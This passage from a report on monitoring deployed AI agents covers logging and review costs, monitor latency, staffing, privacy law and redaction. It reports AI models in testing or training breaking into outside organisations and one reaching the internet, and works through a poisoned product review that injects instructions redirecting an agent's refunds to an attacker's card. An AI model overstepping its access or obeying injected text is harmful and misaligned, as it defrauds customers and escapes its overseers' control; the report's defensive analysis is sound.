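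| Claude models break into three organisations | Testing | April 2026 for the earliest | None before the review of 23 July | 23 to 24 July | Anthropic's staff, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| The malicious package, one of those three | Testing | Not given | About an hour after publication | 24 July | The registry, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model reaches the internet | Training | September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | A person began a review 3 minutes later | OpenAI's monitors |

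In all of these cases the agents were in testing or training, not serving customers. Both companies argue that their products are safer. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Its auto-review mode would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These are the companies' own results, and they apply only if the deployer leaves the safeguards on. They also address deliberate attacks, not mistakes like the one at PocketOS.

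Some alerts are easier for a deployer to interpret than they were for OpenAI's on-call staff. In June, OpenAI's responders explained away an alert about network scanning, which could be part of a hacking test. A customer-service agent has no reason to scan a network, so the same alert would be hard for the retailer to misread. So would an alert that the agent had created an administrator account or contacted an unfamiliar server. Fixed rules can detect all three actions.

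Much the same human failures could happen at the retailer. A team could notice something odd about the refund agent and tell only their own manager. An engineer could repair a tool that an agent had misused and restart the agent without asking why it had misused the tool. Before restarting an agent after an incident, the retailer should therefore have someone review what the agent was trying to do and search earlier reports for the same behaviour.

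The retailer is also more likely to be in Hugging Face's position, with someone else's agents breaking in, than in OpenAI's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in this attack, but its individual moves were familiar. It recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and close monitoring of the accounts that software uses. The refund agent's account, for example, should only look up orders and issue refunds. If it tries anything else, at any hour, the retailer should block the attempt and page someone.

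## What each level costs

Blocking a forbidden action costs the retailer almost nothing, but paging someone at any hour requires paying staff to be on call. The budget below is for the marketplace, whose agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, or a million requests at ten per session. Staff cost far more than storage, and more than a language model that reads only the suspicious sessions.

| Assumption | Value |
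|---|---|
| Minimal record | 1 KB a request, or 1 GB a day and 365 GB a year |
| Full text and tool results | 20 KB a request, or 20 GB a day and 7.3 TB a year |
| Retention | One year |
| Text that a reviewing model reads | 5,000 tokens a request |
| Price of the reviewing model | $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens |
| Staff | $75 an hour, 1,680 working hours a year each |

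A deployer should replace all of these figures with its own, especially the model prices, which vary widely. The storage prices come from suppliers' public price lists and exclude discounts and free allowances.

### Storage and search

A year of records can cost the marketplace $4 or almost $32,000, depending on how much text it keeps and how quickly staff need to search it. *Amazon CloudWatch*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists prices for its logging service, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* covers its archives. UnderDefense, which sells monitoring on top of Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, collected Sentinel's list prices on 20 October 2026, and Microsoft explains the billing rules. Datadog, the third supplier, publishes its prices in *Pricing*.

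| Where the records go | Minimal records, a year | Full text, a year | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Deep Archive | $4 | $87 | Retrieve files in 12 to 48 hours |
| Sentinel data lake | $74 | $1,475 | Search for a fee, with no alert rules |
| AWS CloudWatch | $209 | $4,176 | Search for a fee, and set alarms |
| Datadog standard index | $657 | $1,351 | Search and set alerts, for 15 days only |
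| Sentinel analytics tier, then the lake | $1,584 | $31,676 | Search and run alert rules for 90 days |

Most of the last figure is the charge for taking data in. The analytics tier costs $4.30 per GB, so 7,300 GB cost $31,390. That price includes 90 days of storage, and keeping the other 275 days' text in the lake adds only $286. Microsoft's standard volume discounts start at 100 GB a day, so the marketplace wouldn't qualify.

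A GB in the analytics tier costs about 1,400 times as much as the same GB in Deep Archive for three months. An archive keeps the data in cheap storage until someone requests it. An indexed system processes every record on arrival, adds its account and card numbers to an index, and keeps that index on machines that run all the time. It can then find one card among millions of records in seconds and test each new record against alert rules. The price a buyer pays also covers the supplier's margin and the rest of its software, so the difference doesn't measure the value of fast search alone.

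Some systems charge for each search instead. Both AWS and Microsoft's lake charge $0.005 for each GB that a query scans, so searching a year's text once costs $36.50. That is cheap for an investigation, but the charges add up when software repeats the query. On AWS, a query that scanned the last 24 hours of text every minute would cost $52,560 a year. Scanning only the last five minutes each time would cost about $183. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* advises users to narrow the time range and to check saved queries that run on a schedule.

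If the marketplace sends the minimal records to Sentinel's analytics tier and the full text to the lake, it pays about $3,060 a year, a tenth of the price of indexing everything. The refund amount and the destination card are in the minimal records, so the most important alert rules still work. A rule that looks for suspicious wording wouldn't work, because the text is in the lake.

Datadog instead charges by the event, at $1.70 per million indexed, so a 20 KB event costs the same to index as a 1 KB one. But if the marketplace logged seven separate steps for each request, its full-text bill would rise from $1,351 to about $5,070.

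Published estimates need checking too. *Understand New Sentinel Pricing Model with Sentinel Data Lake Tier* (Aaida_Aboobakkar, 2025), a post on Microsoft's forum, prices 10 GB of data a day, kept for two years, at $1,520 a month if it starts in the analytics tier and $202 if it goes straight to the lake. Both totals appear to ignore that Microsoft bills lake storage at a sixth of the data's original size. Correcting for this and adding the lake's processing fee gives about $1,403 and $76 a month.

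AI logs can also grow faster than traffic. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a deployer that stores each model call in full keeps many copies of the same text. The deployer can avoid this by storing each message once and using a reference to it in later log entries.

### Dashboards and fixed rules

Live metrics cost little because they are small. AWS charges $0.30 a month for each custom metric and $0.10 a month for each basic alarm, so 50 of each cost $240 a year. An alarm that uses AWS's anomaly detection costs $0.30 a month because it counts as three metrics.

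Breaking a metric down too finely can be expensive. AWS counts every combination of labels as a separate metric, so a chart of refunds for each of 100,000 customers could cost up to $12,000 a month. The marketplace should keep totals in its metrics and look up individual customers in its logs.

Testing every record against security rules costs more. *Datadog Logs Pricing*, a guide by Datadog's competitor SigNoz, lists Datadog's SIEM at $5 per million events analysed, or $1,825 a year for one record per request. Putting the same records through Sentinel's analytics tier costs a similar $1,584.

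### Review by a language model

A model that read every request would process 5 billion tokens a day, which would cost $10,000 at $2 per million. Its verdicts, at 200 tokens each and $10 per million, would add $2,000, bringing the total to $12,000 a day, or $4.4 million a year. If a cheap screen selected 1% of the traffic for the model to review, the review would cost $120 a day, or $43,800 a year. The marketplace's detector would work as this screen, since it flags about 1% of sessions.

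The estimate assumes that the model reads each session once. If it reread the whole session so far after every request, a ten-request session that grew by 5,000 tokens per request would require it to read 275,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Many providers charge less when the model reuses its earlier processing of the same text, which reduces the extra cost.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking all of a model's traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running it. At Google DeepMind, they instead used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it works. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it reuses computation the model has already done. They then sent only the cases in which the probe was uncertain to a language model. In tests on requests for help with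 cyberattacks, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, but it did little to stop attackers who adapted their wording to get past it.

Anthropic has used the same approach to reduce the computation needed for its filters against requests for help with dangerous weapons. An earlier version added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a system combining probes with a second stage uses a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

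Screening can cost more than the review it is meant to reduce. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first stage was a model about a third as expensive as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. For every $100 the second stage would have cost on all traffic, the first stage cost $33 and the second $10, so screening took 77% of the budget. At the marketplace, a screening model at even a tenth of the reviewer's price would cost $1,200 a day, ten times as much as the review itself. The total stays near $120 a day only if the screen is a statistical test or something equally cheap.

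Probes would be cheap enough, but they read the model's internal activity, which a retailer that rents its model can't access. The retailer would have to run an open-weight model itself or rely on the provider's filters, which don't account for the retailer's refund rules.

### The delay that monitors add

A check that can block an action delays the customer, while a review that runs on copies of the logs does not. Recent measurements of this delay range from a few hundredths of a second to more than three minutes per task. Because they come from different models, machines and tasks, they are more useful for understanding what causes delay than for ranking products.

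The number of checks affects cost and delay the most. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents in which a language model judges critical requests to the operating system, such as opening a sensitive file. The monitor made 7.8 judgments per task on average, which raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. A similar system that made 63.7 model calls per task raised the cost by 364% and the time by 356%. A third, which used only fixed rules, added no model cost and hardly any delay. The cost percentages look large partly because the agent was cheap to run. The 38% increase came to about a third of a cent per task.

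Calling the model only for doubtful cases removes most of the delay. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), each judgment by the model takes 1.2 seconds, so checking both actions in an average session would take 2.4 seconds. Fixed checks on where the agent's inputs came from settle all but 3.1% of cases before the model is called. This cuts the average delay to 0.07 seconds, though a customer whose case goes to the model still waits more than a second.

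The length of the verdict also affects the delay. *Persona Guardrail* produces a single token, with a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds before any network time. It reads at most 4,096 tokens, so one of the marketplace's 5,000-token requests wouldn't fit. *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 195 tokens per check and takes 0.6 seconds, which added up to 7% of total task time in its tests. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks text while the model is still writing it, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 12% on a reply of 1,024 tokens.

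Monitors that make the agent try again are slower still. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes one that sends risky plans back to the agent with comments. The monitor raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7 seconds, including the agent's second attempts.

For the broken kettle, a single check of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds before the refund would lengthen the six-second response by 10% to 20%.

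### Staff

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. At 40 hours per person, that is 4.2 people, so the marketplace would have to hire five before allowing for leave or training. If each person works 1,680 hours a year, the seat needs 5.2 people and costs $657,000 a year. Hiring may also be difficult, since Rao and colleagues list finding staff who understand AI among the challenges of monitoring.

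Paying existing staff to be on call is much cheaper. At an assumed $500 a week, it costs $26,000 a year, but several people have to share the duty, and each will take longer to respond than someone already at a desk.

Outsourcing is a third option. If one analyst watched ten companies at once, each company's share of the seat would be $65,700 before the supplier's profit, though this figure is an illustration, not a market price. UnderDefense advertises a 20-minute commitment on critical alerts. An attacker taking $250 a minute would take $5,000 in that time. Outside analysts also need access to the records and a written list of what they may switch off, and they won't know about business events such as a promotion the marketplace started on Tuesday.

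Software can do some of the checking. Datadog estimates that an automated investigation uses about 2.5 credits, or $2.50 on an annual plan, while ten minutes of a person's time costs $12.50. Datadog sells these investigations mainly to find the causes of faults, so the marketplace would have to test whether they work on refund fraud.

### The whole budget

The table adds one level at a time and rounds the totals to the nearest thousand dollars. It assumes that storage is split as described above and that staff search the full year's text once a month.

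| Level | Software and storage | Staff | Added each year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protected logs | $85 | $23,400 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 2. Full traces | $1,913 | $15,600 | $18,000 | $41,000 |
| 3. Dashboards and fixed rules | $1,750 | $65,000 | $67,000 | $108,000 |
| 4. Anomaly detection with model review | $43,800 | $171,300 | $215,000 | $323,000 |
| A desk staffed at all hours | None | $498,700 | $499,000 | $822,000 |

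The staff costs rest on these assumptions:

- Level 1 takes six hours a week to read the results of the nightly searches, read twenty sessions and keep the collection running.
- Level 2 takes another four hours a week to maintain the traces.
- Level 3 takes ten hours a week to tune rules and answer alerts, plus the on-call pay.
- Level 4 takes ten hours a week for baselines and planted attacks, and nearly five hours a day to check the 29 alerts that remain after the model's review.
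- A desk staffed at all hours replaces the on-call pay and the separate checking of alerts.

Building all four levels might take another 1,200 hours, or $90,000, with half of it going to level 4.

Software and storage make up less than 4% of the yearly cost of the first three levels, so a smaller organization would save little. With 10,000 requests a day, its storage bill would fall by 99%, but someone would still have to maintain the rules and be on call.

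At level 4, the model's review is expensive, but it costs less than having people check all 1,009 of the detector's daily alerts, which would cost $4.6 million a year at ten minutes per alert. If each check took 30 minutes instead of ten, the 29 alerts remaining after the model's review would cost an extra $265,000 a year.

### What the money could save

Deployers currently have to estimate for themselves how much money monitoring saves a live service, because neither the suppliers' price lists nor the research on overhead measures it. Datadog and UnderDefense advertise faster investigations, but they are selling their own products. The US government's experience with M-21-31 produced figures on compliance but not on losses. Comparing losses and staff hours over a year at similar services with and without each level would give better evidence.

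The savings from shorter investigations are the easiest to calculate. If full traces cut an investigation from eight hours to two, they save $450 of staff time. Level 2 then pays for itself at about 39 investigations a year, and a marketplace of this size could easily have that many once customer complaints and ordinary faults are included.

Faster alerts limit losses from an ongoing attack. An attacker who began taking $250 a minute at midnight would have $135,000 by 9 a.m., when staff read the results of the nightly search. If a live alert led someone to end the session after 15 minutes, the loss would be $3,750. The savings from one such attack every two years would almost cover the $67,000 annual cost of level 3.

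Runaway spending is also easy to count. An agent stuck in a loop that sends 50,000 tokens every six seconds spends $60 an hour at the assumed price. Twenty such agents running unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend would cost $72,000. Google's anomaly detector looks for escalating token use, according to Help Net Security. But a spending limit on each agent would prevent most of this loss without a detector.

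Level 4 is the hardest to justify, so it is the best place to apply the decision rule, which asks whether n × d × s exceeds C:

- n is 3,650 harmful sessions a year, from the earlier assumption of ten a day.
- d is 0.17. If fixed rules stop 60% of attacks, 40% remain. The detector and the reviewing model together catch 85.5% of those, or 34% of all attacks, and staff see half of them in time to save the money.
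- s is $250, since the agent can't issue large refunds.
- C is $230,000, which is the yearly $215,000 plus a third of the cost of building level 4.

3,650 × 0.17 × $250 = $155,000

The marketplace would lose money on level 4. Level 4 would break even only if there were about 15 harmful sessions a day, or if the average loss were about $370.

Level 4 can pay for itself if software holds suspicious refunds instead of waiting for staff. All detected attacks are then caught in time, so d doubles to 0.34 and the saving rises to $310,000. But about 20 honest customers a day also have to wait. If each delay costs $5 in goodwill, C rises to $266,500, a little less than the saving. If each costs $50, like the wrongful stops in the earlier example, C rises to $595,000 and exceeds the saving.

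A desk staffed at all hours can't pay for itself on refunds. It would have to prevent about 5.5 extra losses of $250 every day, but level 4 detects only 3.4 attacks a day that the fixed rules miss. The desk makes financial sense only for a system that can do much more damage, such as the coding agent. There, the desk would roughly break even by preventing one $1 million loss every two years, provided the damage unfolded slowly enough for the person on duty to stop it.

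## Personal data and legal duties in the records

Full text is cheap to store, but it contains other people's private information, and the budget doesn't account for the harm a leak would cause. A customer who reports a broken kettle may say that it scalded her, describe the injury and paste in part of a bank statement to prove that she paid. The retailer's agent needs little of this to issue a refund, but a full trace keeps all of it.

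### The case for recording less

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on a lawsuit against OpenAI, cites researchers who found full names, addresses and ID numbers in 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations totalling more than 43 million words. It argues that deleting names doesn't make such logs anonymous, because researchers keep finding ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets. For example, a neighbour might recognise the scalded customer from her town, her injury and the date, even if her name were deleted.

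Logs that copy documents can also expose them to people who aren't allowed to open the originals. Suppose only three people at the retailer are allowed to open a lawyer's advice on a planned takeover, and one of them asks the document-search assistant to summarise it. The trace of that request now contains the advice, so security staff and engineers can read it, as can the supplier that hosts the traces and the company whose language model reviews them.

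A central log store is a more valuable target than any single account because it holds everyone's conversations. OpenAI has warned that keeping logs for longer, especially deleted chats, creates new risks of a breach, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, because it was resisting a demand for those logs as evidence, but the warning is sound. Staff can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but they have no way to revoke leaked personal details such as a customer's medical history.

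A company may also lose business if it keeps data longer than it promised. When a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally delete, Willison thought paying customers might switch to providers that could still delete data as promised.

### What leaked from DeepSeek and Mixpanel

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz reports that it found the database within minutes. It identified about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing subdomains, looked for unusual open ports and found two that led to the database. One table, `log_stream`, had over a million entries, the oldest from 6 January, including plain-text chat history, API keys (which programs use like passwords) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The table had columns for timestamps, services and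 span names, so it was the kind of telemetry that engineers collect to run a service.

Visitors had full control of the database, so an intruder could probably have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz says it only listed what was there, and DeepSeek promptly closed the database. Wiz's account doesn't give the number of people affected or establish whether anyone else had got in first. One request can produce many log entries, so a million entries may represent fewer than a million chats.

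The other leak, in November 2025, came from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that OpenAI used to see how people used its developer platform's website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what they may have taken: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The hackers got no chats, prompts, replies, API usage data, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI later said the leak also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the developer platform.

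The Mixpanel leak included no conversations because it affected only Mixpanel's systems, and OpenAI had used Mixpanel only for web analytics. OpenAI warned its users that the stolen details could still be used for phishing. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (accounts differ), but OpenAI didn't receive the affected dataset until 25 November. A retailer that sends full traces to an outside observability supplier could face a similar delay with far more sensitive data.

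### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to keep logs. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts the system on the market, which may not be the company that supplies the underlying model.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks |
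| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

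A refund agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer can decide how long to keep that agent's logs. If it also used AI to rank job applicants, then from December 2027 it would have to keep that system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months.

The Act requires records of events, but generally not the full text of every prompt. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is an exception because the log must include the input behind each match. For other high-risk systems, the deployer has to work out which events would reveal a risk. A hiring system that logged only the time and the applicant's score would probably record too little, because nobody could tell from the log that hidden text in a CV had raised the score.

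### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what the retailer may keep about customers in the EU. Two rules in Article 5 matter most for logs. Data minimisation means personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means a company may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires.

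Neither rule prohibits security logs. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The retailer therefore needs a reason for each field it logs. It can justify recording the destination card of every refund because its main fraud rule depends on that field. Keeping the full text of a chat about kettle colours is harder to justify, particularly after a year.

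Logging health data is even harder to justify, because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless one of a list of conditions applies, and ordinary security monitoring isn't one of them. The scalded customer volunteered her medical details, but the retailer still needs a lawful basis for storing them. The Article 9 restriction is the best legal argument for removing such details before they reach the log.

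The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and companies can often meet it by logging events without keeping whole conversations. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, so a company may keep records longer if it can show why it needs to. ASD's ACSC warns that intrusions can go undiscovered for 18 months. That is a reason to keep records of refunds and permissions that long, but a weak reason to keep every customer's messages.

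A company that breaches the GDPR's basic principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the maximum for failing to keep required logs is €15 million or 3%. A deployer that keeps every log to be safe may therefore be taking a larger legal risk than one that keeps too few.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their work. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

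OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use through its API. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or replies.

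OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company agreed to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the saved data. The exclusion matters because a US court order is not in itself a legal obligation under the GDPR, where only obligations under EU or member-state law qualify.

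The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logged conversations, and provisionally accepted 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then offered to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that handing over all 20 million would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court.

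Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Even conversations containing no copied material were relevant because they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court considered users' privacy adequately protected by the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the data. In March 2026 Judge Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

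The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the court to penalise it. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting logs after the order. OpenAI denies violating the order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can settle issues without a trial.

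The case gives deployers a reason to record less, because a company that expects a lawsuit in the US must stop deleting relevant records, even if its privacy policy commits it to deleting them. It may also have to disclose sessions that it considers irrelevant. A deployer should find out what its provider keeps and for how long. Data Privacy and Security Insider recommends that contracts also cover what happens if a court demands the logs.

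But the logs also helped OpenAI. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers argue that deletions and substitutions skewed the sample, but OpenAI could not have made its argument without records. A retailer accused of cheating customers out of refunds would likewise have trouble defending itself if it had deleted its records.

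### Ways to keep less

Deployers can reduce the risk of a leak without giving up logs altogether, though each method makes some investigations harder.

An investigator can still search for exact copies of a text when the logs store hashes instead of the text itself. If the retailer finds one poisoned review, it can hash the review and search every session for the same hash, but this will miss any copy in which the attacker has changed even a comma.

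Splitting the retention periods means keeping the text for a short time and the metadata for much longer. The retailer might delete messages after 30 days but keep times, tools, amounts and document numbers for 18 months. If it discovers the refund fraud after six months, it can still list every session that retrieved review 5512, and it can read the review if it keeps old versions, but it can't read what the customers wrote. A 30-day limit would also have erased Anthropic's earliest evidence, which was at least 84 days old when its search began. The retailer can save some evidence by keeping the text of any session that triggers an alert, but this doesn't help with attacks that don't trigger one. Metadata can also be sensitive. A record that someone used a clinic's tool for booking cancer appointments reveals a lot about them, even without the text of the conversation.

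Two-person access leaves the text intact and limits who can read it. An investigator requests particular sessions and gives a reason, a colleague approves, and the system opens those sessions for a few hours and logs everything the investigator reads. Neither a curious employee nor someone with one stolen password can then read the sessions alone. Waiting for approval slows investigations, especially at night, so an emergency override can open the sessions immediately and notify a manager, who reviews the reason the next day. Two-person approval would not have protected DeepSeek's logs, because the database required no login. The retailer should therefore also encrypt the text and keep the key elsewhere.

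Aggregate analysis lets staff study conversations without reading them. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, works roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details.
2. An embedding model places similar conversations close together, and software divides them into clusters.
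3. A language model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private information.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for anything that could identify someone.
5. Staff browse the remaining clusters, which the system arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Clio can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single sessions would miss. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. The retailer could use the same approach to study its normal traffic or investigate a sudden rise in refunds. The approach would be a poor way to find a rare attack. If the poisoned review hijacked five sessions in a month and the minimum cluster size were 50, the system would drop those sessions or include them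 in a larger cluster called "refunds for kitchen goods", where they would be hard to notice. A summary also can't show which card received the money, so the retailer would still need individual records to prove fraud.

### How redaction can hide an attack

Redaction masks sensitive details before the record is stored. A program searches the text for patterns such as card numbers and email addresses, often with the help of a language model that recognises names. Redaction protects customers if the log leaks, but it can also remove the facts that distinguish an attack from ordinary business.

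Suppose review 5512 tells support agents that refunds for the kettle must now go to the card ending in 7731. A customer who paid with the card ending in 4410 asks for her money back. The agent reads the review and sends $250 to the attacker. The retailer's redaction program replaces every card number with the same mask:

| Fact | What happened | After masking | With keyed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
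| Card that paid | ...4410 | XXXX | card-k3f |
| Card named in the review | ...7731 | XXXX | card-p8w |
| Card that received the refund | ...7731 | XXXX | card-p8w |

The nightly search for refunds to a different card reports nothing because both card numbers appear as XXXX. Counting refunds by destination doesn't help either, because they all seem to go to the same card. Someone who opened the review would still notice its odd instruction, but nothing would prompt them to open it. An attacker who knew how the masking program worked could also hide the instruction in a delivery address, and if the program masks whole addresses, it would remove the instruction from the log.

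Keyed tokens, shown in the last column, prevent the first problem. The program combines each card number with a secret key and runs the result through a hash function, so the same card always produces the same token. The search now shows that card-k3f paid and card-p8w received the refund. An investigator can see that the money went to the card in the review, without learning either card number.

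The key is necessary because card numbers are easy to guess. If a card number has 16 digits, someone who knows the first six and last four has only a million combinations to try, and the check digit cuts that to 100,000. A computer can hash them all in well under a second. The retailer should store the key separately from the log and treat the tokens as personal data, since it can still link them to customers.

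The retailer can also run its alert rules on the original text before redacting it, and store the results. This preserves the alerts for attacks it can already detect, but a detector it buys next year can analyze only the redacted text.

Redaction caused a similar problem in the OpenAI case. In December 2025 OpenAI handed over the sample of chats after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, Judge Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say it still masks many of their names and web domains, which they would use to find copies of their articles. This is one side's account. A deployer can easily test its own logs for the same problem by planting a fake attack, redacting the record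 and asking someone who doesn't know the answer to find it.

### When the provider keeps no data

A deployer can still keep its own records under a zero data retention agreement. The retailer's application can log everything it sends and receives, along with the tool calls, permissions and results. It can't record reasoning that the provider doesn't send back, and its logs may show only that a filter blocked a request, not why.

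Zero retention leaves the retailer without a backup. OpenAI normally keeps API inputs and outputs in its logs for 30 days, so a customer whose own logging failed could at least ask it for help. Without those logs, the missing conversations are lost, and OpenAI has no stored text to search for the same attack on other customers.

To make up for this, the retailer can send all model calls through a gateway, a small program outside the agent that keeps its own record of the traffic, like the one Dai and colleagues tested. The retailer can also compare that record with the provider's bill, because a provider that charges by the token has to count tokens even if it stores no text. If the bill shows 1,020 million tokens for the month and the gateway recorded 1,000 million, the gateway missed 20 million tokens, or about 4,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each. The agent may be bypassing the gateway,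 or someone may have stolen the API key.

Zero retention at the provider doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. If the gateway sends full conversations to an outside observability supplier, that supplier can leak them, and a court can order the retailer to produce them. The retailer should keep the conversations on systems it controls and send the supplier only metrics and metadata, unless the supplier's contract sets equally strict limits on retention.
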